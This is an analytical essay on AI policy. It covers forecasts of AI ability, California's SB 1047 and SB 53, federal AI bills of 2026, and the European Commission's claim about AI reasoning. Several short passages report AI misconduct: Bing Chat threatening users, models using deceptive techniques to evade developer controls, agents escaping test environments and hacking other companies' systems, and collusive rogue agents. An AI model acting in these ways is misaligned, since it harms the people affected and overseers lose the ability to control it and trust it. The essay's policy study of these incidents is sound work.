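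The stronger half of the evidence shows that forecasts of AI ability were too low. It comes from questions that people answered in advance and includes one measure that isn't a school-style test. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. According to Anthropic, the best model's length was about an hour and a half in early 2025 and 12 hours a year later. At the earlier rate of doubling every seven months, that eightfold rise would have taken 21 months, so even people who expected the trend to continue forecast too little.

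The other half rests on a few remarks by prominent men, and only Hinton's fits the explanation well. Musk misjudged what his cars could do, which is a mistake about ability. Amodei forecast how quickly his own staff would adopt his company's product, and he was about a year early even though they faced very few obstacles. Forecasts of ability have not always been too low, either. Herbert Simon's predicted date for a computer chess champion was 30 years too early. The pattern may hold only for a period when developers were rapidly increasing their spending on models.

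### What each mistake does to a risk assessment

When a forecast of a dangerous ability is too low, it leads to a missed warning. The hypothetical safety rule in the opening section was worth adopting if the probability of the ability was above 20%. An official who used the superforecasters' average of 9.7% would have waited, while one who used the specialists' 24.6% would have acted. An AI that wins a mathematics medal harms nobody, but an official who forecast AI's ability to write attack code in the same way would probably make the same mistake. A government that relied on the seven-month trend in early 2025 would also have scheduled its tests of 12-hour tasks for nine months after models could do them.

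If a forecast overestimates AI ability, an official worried about very capable systems is likely to act on a false alarm, for example by making a costly rule against an ability that does not arrive. An official worried about unreliable systems may instead relax too soon. A city that believed Musk in 2019 might have let cars drive themselves before they could do it safely. Hospitals that followed Hinton's advice in 2016 would have had too few new radiologists from about 2021, since the training takes roughly five years.

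A forecast that is wrong only about timing can still be useful. Suppose an official had treated AI writing 90% of a leading developer's code as a sign that AI would soon speed up its own development, and had started work in March 2025 on a rule that took two years to bring into force. When Amodei's deadline passed, the share was about half, and critics could reasonably have called the rule premature. But the rule would have taken effect in March 2027, six months after the month in which Anthropic reported passing 90%.

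## California and Congress: writing law while ability is disputed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill to prevent disasters that no AI model had yet caused. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that rules for AI should be based on evidence. A year later he signed a milder law, and by the end of 2026 members of Congress had proposed federal laws stricter than either. The people debating these measures disagreed about how much proof a government needs before it acts, but they seldom asked whether AI models really reason. They had to describe a dangerous model in legal language without settling what goes on inside it.

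### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, SB 1047, to cover models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about four months to reach 10²⁶. Probably no model on the market in 2024 had used that many. The bill also covered companies that spent $10 million or more modifying one of these models, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

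The bill would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent severe harm, which West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024) explains as mass casualties or very costly property damage. The bill set the threshold for property damage at $500 million. Developers would also have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. A state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen developers, and the attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

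Supporters relied on forecasts, such as a letter signed by Geoffrey Hinton warning that the most powerful models might soon help people get biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Opponents focused on the evidence available at the time. Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to Newsom with several colleagues that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote her in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Both sides could have been right, because a model that couldn't help anyone make a weapon in 2024 might have a successor that could.

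The companies that opposed the bill mostly didn't play down their own models' abilities. OpenAI argued that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", according to the law firm Linklaters. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, also warned that it would harm American innovation. Her AI company, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024). Anthropic asked for changes to the bill, got some of them, and then told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

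### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he described AI's capabilities as growing "at an impressive pace" and agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

He presumably meant that someone should measure how fast models were improving and project the trend forward. That was reasonable, but he didn't say who should do it or what result would satisfy him, so nobody could tell whether they had met his standard of evidence. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament had tried something similar and expected much slower progress than occurred. The evidence was also changing quickly. OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, 17 days before the veto.

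Newsom's other objections included a reason to widen the bill and a reason to narrow it. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as large ones, and he complained that the bill would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He preferred rules that depended on whether a company used AI in a risky setting, for critical decisions, or with sensitive data.

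Rules of that kind suit a program that calculates drug doses, because an inspector can visit the hospital where the risk arises, but not a program that writes attack code, because the attacker chooses the setting. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point about the veto, arguing that nobody can enforce limits on how people use unsafe systems if companies are allowed to build them.

The demand for evidence was probably not the only reason for Newsom's decision. He began his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and earlier that month he had said publicly that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect". But because he had asked for evidence, he had to commission some.

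### The working group and SB 53

Newsom asked Li to lead a group of experts with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their June 2025 report was more favourable to regulation than Li's opposition to SB 1047 might have suggested.

The group compared AI with the early internet, tobacco and fossil fuels. Early choices about the internet's security had proved hard to reverse. Tobacco companies had known more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public. Oil companies' own scientists had predicted global warming fairly accurately decades before most governments acted. The group concluded that governments should make AI companies disclose what they know, and should count well-founded projections as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened. It also reported that evidence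 of AI helping novices with weapons had grown since its March draft.

Lofgren had complained that there was little evidence of harm. By the group's standard, evidence would also include a company's test showing that a model could soon help someone make a weapon, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written.

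| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations to train |
| Who has the heaviest duties | All developers of such models | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to take reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut models down | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
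| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Public report with each new model | No | Yes |

Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for singling out models by their size, yet SB 53 sets its threshold at the same number of computing operations, so this objection can't have been decisive. The burden on companies had changed. Under SB 53 a large developer must publish a safety plan and follow it, but the company decides how strict the plan is. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all the law's duties.

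New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same components, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements its law will affect AI policy well beyond the state. Cuéllar, a coauthor, is partly assessing the results of his own advice.

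### How much evidence to ask for

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 colleagues, including Li, made the best-known argument for a high evidence threshold. They wrote that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of proof for the risks. They proposed that researchers list the possible risks, measure how much AI adds to each, list the possible rules and then draw up a plan matching rules to conditions.

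A government with such a plan could act quickly once the evidence arrived, so this is not an argument for doing nothing. There are other good reasons to wait. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to find out how much danger AI adds to that of existing computers before they write new rules. If a criminal can get the same help from a library, a rule for AI does not make anyone safer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody has past data for checking estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, so an official who acts on such an estimate is relying on somebody's intuition.

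An early rule can also measure the wrong thing. Wiener's bill set a threshold for the computation used to train a model. But o1-preview, released two weeks after the legislature passed the bill, got better answers partly by doing more computation while answering, and the threshold did not include that computation. A legislature may need years to correct the wrong number in a statute.

Casper and colleagues reply that a government that demands too much evidence may never get it, because the companies have most of it. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong, so other developers learned little. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because a court could use the documents against them. A technology may also look safe until its first disaster.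 The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

They also accuse the other side of repeating an old tactic. They print three quotations without names and invite readers to guess who said what. The quotations, which are hard to tell apart, come from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act against tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", a 1990 article against action on climate change, and Lofgren's letter about SB 1047.

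The resemblance shows that people can use this argument in bad faith, but not that Lofgren did or that she was wrong. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was resisting existing evidence. In 2024 nobody had seen an AI model cause mass casualties. Like the story of Rutherford, these famous cases can't show how often people who urge delay are wrong. The comparison is stronger in another respect, because tobacco and oil companies had private knowledge that the public needed, and AI companies are in a similar position.

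Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 researchers had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta and Li's World Labs. The researchers later added a note that some of them had other affiliations, but did not name any. Readers deserved to know about these ties, but the ties do not weaken the argument for a high standard of proof.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce information. Bommasani and colleagues demanded strong proof only for highly committal policies,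 and they also favoured incident reporting and a registry. The two groups found it hard to agree about SB 1047 because it combined a process rule, the requirement to write a safety plan, with a substantive one, a duty to prevent severe harm that could stop a company from releasing a model.

The invented safety rule from the opening section shows when a disclosure rule is worth having. If the safety rule costs 10 units a year, the skeptic waits and expects to lose 4, while the enthusiast acts and expects to lose 8. Suppose a disclosure rule costing 1 unit a year would settle the question in one year instead of two. The skeptic's expected loss would fall to 2 and the enthusiast's to 4. Including the cost of disclosure, they would expect to lose 3 and 5, so both would be better off even if they still disagreed about AI.

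That result depends on the disclosures being informative. If companies publish vague plans and the question still takes two years to settle, both people have wasted 2 units. Casper and colleagues try to prevent this with their list of 15 measures, which includes independent risk assessments and letting courts compare a company's documents with its competitors'. By their count, the United States had only one of the 15 in February 2025, a government AI institute. SB 53 added several, such as incident reports and whistleblower protections, but not independent assessments or court comparisons.

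### Whose account of AI the Senate heard

Until companies have to disclose more, lawmakers depend heavily on what witnesses choose to tell them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the statements by theme and found three ideas that company representatives put forward and senators took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies should be free to develop it because it would spread American values.

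Some of the witnesses' caution was lost as the hearings went on. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company hoped to build tools that would one day help with problems such as climate change and cancer, but that its current systems couldn't do this. At the next hearing the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, named curing cancer as one of AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also said he didn't think a pause in AI development would happen, although he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

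Christina Montgomery of IBM asked the senators for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. Newsom made much the same argument in his veto message 16 months later, though Leach doesn't examine whether the governor got it from the industry.

Leach's claim that witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry is too strong. The study gives the industry's share as ten of 16 participants, though its own total is 21. The ten seem to include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, who are listed as both academics and industry. Marcus is a leading skeptic, and Bengio had called for a pause. Without them, eight of the 21 witnesses came from technology companies. The senators also heard from Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

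The study quotes typical statements but doesn't count how often anyone made them, so it can't show that the companies' account prevailed. Leach also treats it as settled that AI models copy rather than learn, a disputed view that is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs of 2026. But the finding about Altman and Blumenthal doesn't depend on that view, because a senator who drops the words "one day" turns a hope into an exaggerated claim however the models work.

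### Describing a dangerous model

Computing power is the easiest thing to put in a statute because a company knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, and counting them doesn't require agreement about whether AI systems reason. The count is a poor guide to danger, though, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Casper and colleagues accept this weakness for process rules, where covering a harmless model means some unnecessary paperwork. The weakness matters more when a rule can keep a product off the market.

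The July 2026 version of the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House, uses the same threshold as California, 10²⁶ operations. Officials would have to review the threshold at least every two years and take more efficient methods into account, but they could only raise it. As methods become more efficient, a dangerous model needs less computation, so officials would want to lower the threshold, which the bill would forbid. Newsom's worry about smaller models applies better to this bill than to SB 1047, because California's legislature could at least have amended SB 1047 quickly.

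A second test in the July text is company size. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A "very large" developer must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and a licensed outside organisation must assess its safety work. The Office of Rep. Obernolte quotes a supporter's argument that this lets smaller innovators spend their time on technology instead of red tape. The policy writer Dean Ball also defines a company's AI research spending in his own draft statute, using standard accounting rules.

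Accounts are easy to audit, but a company is covered only if it meets both tests. A laboratory could raise $20 billion from investors, spend it all on training and sell nothing, and it would not count as large. If it also kept its models to itself, officials might know less about it than about any other developer.

Lawmakers can also describe the harm they want to prevent. The July text covers the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model helping with a weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight. The text excludes harm from information that people can get in similar form elsewhere, which puts Casado's test of added danger into legal language. A court could then have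 to decide whether LeCun is right that a language model gives a would-be bioterrorist no more help than a library.

This approach mostly avoids asking how a model works, but not entirely. The listed crimes are acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had committed them. Murder and theft normally require intent, so a company's lawyer could argue that a program without intentions has done nothing comparable. The text also counts a model's use of "deceptive techniques" to get around its developer's controls as a serious incident. The drafters were more careful here and excluded deception during tests designed to provoke it. This addresses Summerfield and colleagues' complaint that some research on scheming only shows models doing what researchers set them up to do. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state laws with a June federal draft, notes that the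 states already counted such deception and the draft did not.

Testing what a model can do comes closest to measuring what officials want to know. But officials may miss an ability if they test badly, as the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Whoever chooses the tests also has a great deal of power. Under the July text, developers set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, subject to minimum government requirements and, for the biggest companies, outside assessment.

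Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar tried to write a law based on a list of traits. Sanders announced on 3 September 2026 that he would seek a permanent ban on superintelligence. The same day, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president said might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill followed on 23 September and would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026).

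Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence in two ways. A system qualifies if its "cognitive performance and capabilities" equal or surpass those of humans on many kinds of task, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits. Critics, including the magazine Reason in November, say that AI people already use has these traits.

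The main definition has the same difficulty, because its reach depends on which humans and how many tasks a court has in mind. Several products on the market probably qualify if the court compares them with an average adult on written tests, but perhaps none do if it compares them with the best expert in every field. The word "cognitive" also raises the argument that the other definitions avoid. A company might call Emily Bender to testify that no language model has cognitive capabilities at all. The part about disempowering humanity is closer to the danger that worries Sanders, but nobody can test for it directly without taking an enormous risk.

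### The federal bills of late 2026

By then lawmakers were citing incidents as well as forecasts. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that researchers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and that AI was advancing much faster than people had assumed. Rep. Sara Jacobs said in her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Such reports are closer than forecasts to the empirical evidence Newsom had asked for.

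Some campaigners claimed more than the incidents showed. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations wrote to the Senate that after the summer's incidents it "should now be clear" that the most advanced systems pose catastrophic and plausibly existential risks. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers shows that it can do so and that its developer failed to stop it. That is a good reason for independent testing, which the organisations also demanded, but it is weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction, which would require many further steps.

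*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress or in draft at the start of December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan revised it | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
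| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent organisations | Companies need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government staff inside the companies | Federal safety standards, liability for unintended actions, and limits on how fast AI improves |

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the only one of these proposals with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. It would have testers examine models before a company used them internally as well as before release. Testing only before release would miss the most capable models if developers kept them to themselves.

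The draft would also let officials set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources companies put into development. Limits on inputs such as computing power are fairly simple to enforce, but limits on capability growth require a scale that measures growth consistently. On a test, a rise from 90% to 95% may be a larger improvement than a rise from 50% to 55%, because the last questions are often the hardest. METR's measure, the length of task a model can complete, would work better, but officials would be relying on one estimate from a limited set of mostly software tasks.

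Companies have also drafted laws. In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. After other safety advocates also objected, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A company can be right about a danger and still propose a rule that suits its business, so lawmakers have to judge its warnings and its bill separately.

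The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a narrower proposal, follows Casper and colleagues' advice to look for evidence first. It would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement in July asking the US government to help develop ways to pace such work. The bill would give officials trend data, something like the "trajectory analysis" that Newsom had found missing two years earlier.

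The SAFE AI Act would require far more. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would begin almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues report that most other measures would not start for 18 months. Some delay is unavoidable, since the government would have to write standards and hire people who can test the models. But if the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it will grow about sixfold in that time. At the faster pace Anthropic reported between early 2025 and early 2026, it would grow more than twentyfold. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, its standards would first apply to the models of December 2028, and officials would have to write them before seeing those models.

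## The European Commission's claim about human reasoning

At the end of 2026, members of Congress were still debating how to define a dangerous AI model. The European Union had defined one two years earlier in its AI Act, without deciding whether any model reasons. Machine reasoning became a public issue in Brussels anyway, because European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen raised it in a speech about money. The Commission proposes EU laws and enforces the AI Act's rules on the most capable models, so it matters what its president believes about these models and where she learned it.

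### One example in a budget speech

On 20 May 2025, von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current seven-year budget, people thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year". In the same speech, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she used AI and natural disasters as examples of things nobody could plan for, and argued that the next budget, for 2028 to 2034, should leave more money uncommitted. She complained that 90% of the current budget had a fixed purpose from the start and that its flexible part was worth less than 4%.

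Her argument would have worked even if the forecast was wrong. If expectations can move by 24 years in about five years, nobody knows how fast AI will improve, and that is a good reason to keep money in reserve. If she had been sure of the date, she would have had a better case for committing money to AI straight away. The remark about AI illustrated a policy of flexibility that she already favoured, partly because the pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine had both forced the EU to improvise.

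### Four names

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission what the remark was based on. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to the Italian news report *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (L'Indipendente, 2025). The Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people. Three run companies that profit from high expectations of AI: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who had signed the 2023 pause letter. Other accounts, such as Combs's *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, name only the three executives.

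At least one of the executives had been more careful than von der Leyen. In October 2024, Amodei wrote that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. If the Commission relied on that passage, it kept the early date and dropped the caveat, much as Senator Blumenthal had dropped Altman's "one day".

The ICCL also noticed that a link in the Commission's answer came from ChatGPT, and it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* quotes a spokesperson's reply that the Commission's staff use AI every day but "there is always human oversight". The link suggests that someone used ChatGPT to look something up, but it doesn't show that a chatbot wrote the answer, let alone the speech.

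### The scientists' letter

On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen from 73 scientists in Europe and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Within four days more than 200 people had signed it. Their fields included computer science, cognitive science, psychology, ethics and sociology, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. The signatories asked her to retract the statement, check companies' marketing claims diligently and seek impartial scientific evidence in future.

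The Czech blogger peberanek reprinted the opening in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*. The signatories called the statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and described the executives' remarks as marketing driven by "profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof". They also worried that Commission staff, who have to judge what AI companies tell them, may find this harder after their president has repeated the companies' claims. In its press release, *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission*, the ICCL added that she was promoting hype instead of dealing with harms such as discrimination and privacy violations.

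The Commission did not retract the statement. A spokesperson said that it was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only "that progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", as quoted in RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. This explanation is hard to reconcile with "we expect this to happen", though von der Leyen had said only that AI would "approach" human reasoning. The spokesperson added that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios. This was a better version of von der Leyen's original argument, and the scientists would have had little to object to if she had used it in May.

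The signatories were doing boundary-work. They distinguished empirical evidence and proof from marketing, and asked the Commission to take its advice from those who relied on evidence and proof, among whom they counted themselves. In Gieryn's terms, they were expelling rivals who had acquired a scientist's authority without doing science. They had a fair case, since a regulator shouldn't learn what a product can do from the people who sell it.

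But they drew too sharp a line between science and marketing. They listed only Amodei, Huang and Altman as von der Leyen's sources and left out Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, who had no model to sell. Including him would have made the dispute partly one among scientists. They also asked too much by demanding formal proof, because nobody can prove a forecast. According to CADE, they stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning, but METR had already published its seven-month doubling trend for software tasks. That trend doesn't measure reasoning directly, but it was evidence that abilities were growing quickly.

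The signatories had professional commitments too. A forum user called Lapra copied out a partial list of them. It includes Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* with Emily Bender, and Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest, who made the "decoys" argument, which no test result could have answered.

### What an interested source is worth

A statement made out of commercial interest is weak evidence, but it may still be true. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will approach human reasoning within a year, and then hears a company head predict it. There is a 90% chance he would say so if it were true and a 60% chance if it were not, because the prediction attracts investors either way. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or about 27%. An expert with no commercial interest might have a 60% chance of making the same prediction if it were true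 and a 10% chance if it were not, so hearing it from him would raise her estimate from 20% to 60%.

Forecasts from two more company heads with the same incentives would add little to the first. Bengio's opinion should have counted for more, though he was himself campaigning for stricter rules. The calculation supports the scientists' request for impartial evidence, but it doesn't justify treating the executives' forecast as refuted because of who made it. An official who did that would have lowered her estimate when she should have raised it slightly.

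### Judging the forecast

By the end of 2026, von der Leyen's forecast that AI would "approach human reasoning" had come true, at least in mathematics and if reasoning is judged by performance. That autumn's AI-assisted proofs, including one of the Riemann hypothesis, made the phrase an understatement in that field. If she meant performance, the scientists were wrong to call her statement inaccurate.

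The forecast is harder to judge in the transfer sense. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. That score is consistent with AI approaching human reasoning without reaching it, but it is still unclear how reliable such systems are in long routine tasks. The forecast remains undecided in the process sense, because these results don't show how the systems reach their answers.

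The word "unscientific" was a separate charge about how the Commission arrived at its forecast, and this one has held up better. The Commission never said what it meant by human reasoning or what would count as approaching it, and it took three months to say where the date came from. A forecast can come true even if the method behind it was unsound. The Commission had sources, but it published no reasoning that anyone could check, so officials can't tell whether to trust its next forecast.

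### What the expectation paid for

Von der Leyen was repeating something the Commission had already put into policy. On 9 April 2025, six weeks before her speech, the Commission published the *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), a strategy for making Europe a leader in AI. In it, the Commission wrote that it expected the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI that matches human abilities across many kinds of task, but it gave no date.

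The sentence is part of the Commission's case for building "gigafactories", computing centres with more than 100,000 advanced chips each. Europe's best public AI supercomputers had up to 25,000. The Commission wanted up to five gigafactories and planned to raise €20 billion for them from public and private investors. If models were about to become much more capable and needed far more computing power, Europe would have to either build the machines or depend on countries that had them.

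In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025), Kris Shrishak of the ICCL and Abeba Birhane, who studies AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, cite this passage as proof that speculation had entered policy. Both signed the letter. They are right that the expectation supported spending. It is less clear how much of the spending depended on it, because the Commission also wanted gigafactories for scientific research and to make Europe less reliant on foreign suppliers, and those reasons would apply to much weaker AI.

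Some of the spending and electricity use they list has little to do with forecasts of human-like reasoning in AI. The Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million for cloud computing between 2020 and 2024, before the speech and mostly before ChatGPT. Its own text-generating tool will cost about €7 million over three years, but such a tool can be worth buying even if it doesn't resemble a human mind. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, but they also served ordinary websites and businesses. The plan to triple Europe's data centre capacity in five to seven years is more closely tied to such forecasts, because planners have to guess how much AI people will want.

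Investment has moved more slowly than the forecast. A year after the strategy came out, the EU had 19 smaller "AI factories" attached to its supercomputers, but the gigafactories were still "coming soon", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*.

### How the AI Act avoids the question

The AI Act touches on reasoning in only a few places. It defines an AI system partly as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs, and an explanatory paragraph at the front says that this ability can enable reasoning. No duty in the Act depends on whether a system really reasons.

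The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, apply to those with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because the comparison is with other models, officials don't have to decide how close a model comes to a human being. Developers of models with systemic risk have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

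Because comparing abilities takes time, the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission and can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It can change the threshold in either direction as training methods improve, which officials could not do under the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

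This threshold is low relative to the gigafactories' computing power. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a machine with 25,000 chips reaches 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days, and one with 100,000 chips in about three. The Commission was therefore planning to help pay for machines that could, in less than a week, produce a model presumed to pose systemic risk. A government can consistently fund such machines and regulate the models they produce, but the same expectation of rapid progress ought to affect both decisions.

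A definition based on the most advanced models can miss dangerous models that trail them. If the leading models can help someone attack a hospital's network, models a year behind will probably be able to do the same a year later. Because those models won't match the leaders at that point, the strict rules will cover them only through the computing threshold or a decision by the Commission. A fixed test of whether a model can carry out such an attack would track the danger better, though someone would have to keep the test up to date.

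The scientific panel also partly meets the letter's third request. The European Commission publishes biographies and declarations of interest for the panel's members, who include Bengio. Outsiders can therefore check who is advising the Commission without waiting three months, though the declarations can't guarantee that the advice will be right or that the president's speechwriters will ask for it.

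In 2026 the Commission began seeking evidence from the models themselves. That May it welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5 and said it wanted the same for Anthropic's Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI’s intention to give it access to GPT-5.5* (2026). A spokesperson said access would help it deal with "certain security concerns". On 31 July it presented a team of 38 people to enforce the rules, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Another open letter, whose signatories included Bengio and Stuart Russell, urged the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. The Commission had previously cited Bengio in support of a forecast about progress.

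### Why the EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems

Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, which it calls high-risk when a mistake could seriously harm someone's safety or rights. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, has to manage the software's risks, document how it works and make sure that people can oversee it. The EU postponed these duties through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of duties would have begun. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates.

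| Duties | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | No change |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Commission's main explanation was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act requires a company to make its system accurate and robust, and a standard sets out how to measure accuracy and what to record. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it is obeying the law. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In September 2025 the Ombudsman also opened an inquiry into how these bodies draw up AI standards, after a civil society group objected that they don't have to publish the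 minutes of their meetings with the Commission, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman questions Commission’s lack of transparency*.

Missing standards only partly explain the delay. The Act allows the Commission to write its own specifications when standards are late, but the Commission chose to move the dates instead. Concerns about competitiveness help explain that choice. In April 2025, when it announced the gigafactories, the Commission indicated that it was open to amending the Act, according to the Irish Examiner's *EU to build AI gigafactories in €20bn push*. That July, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause. Letters cited in Amnesty International's *Open Letter* show that campaigners organised against a delay the same month. The Commission proposed the amendment in November.

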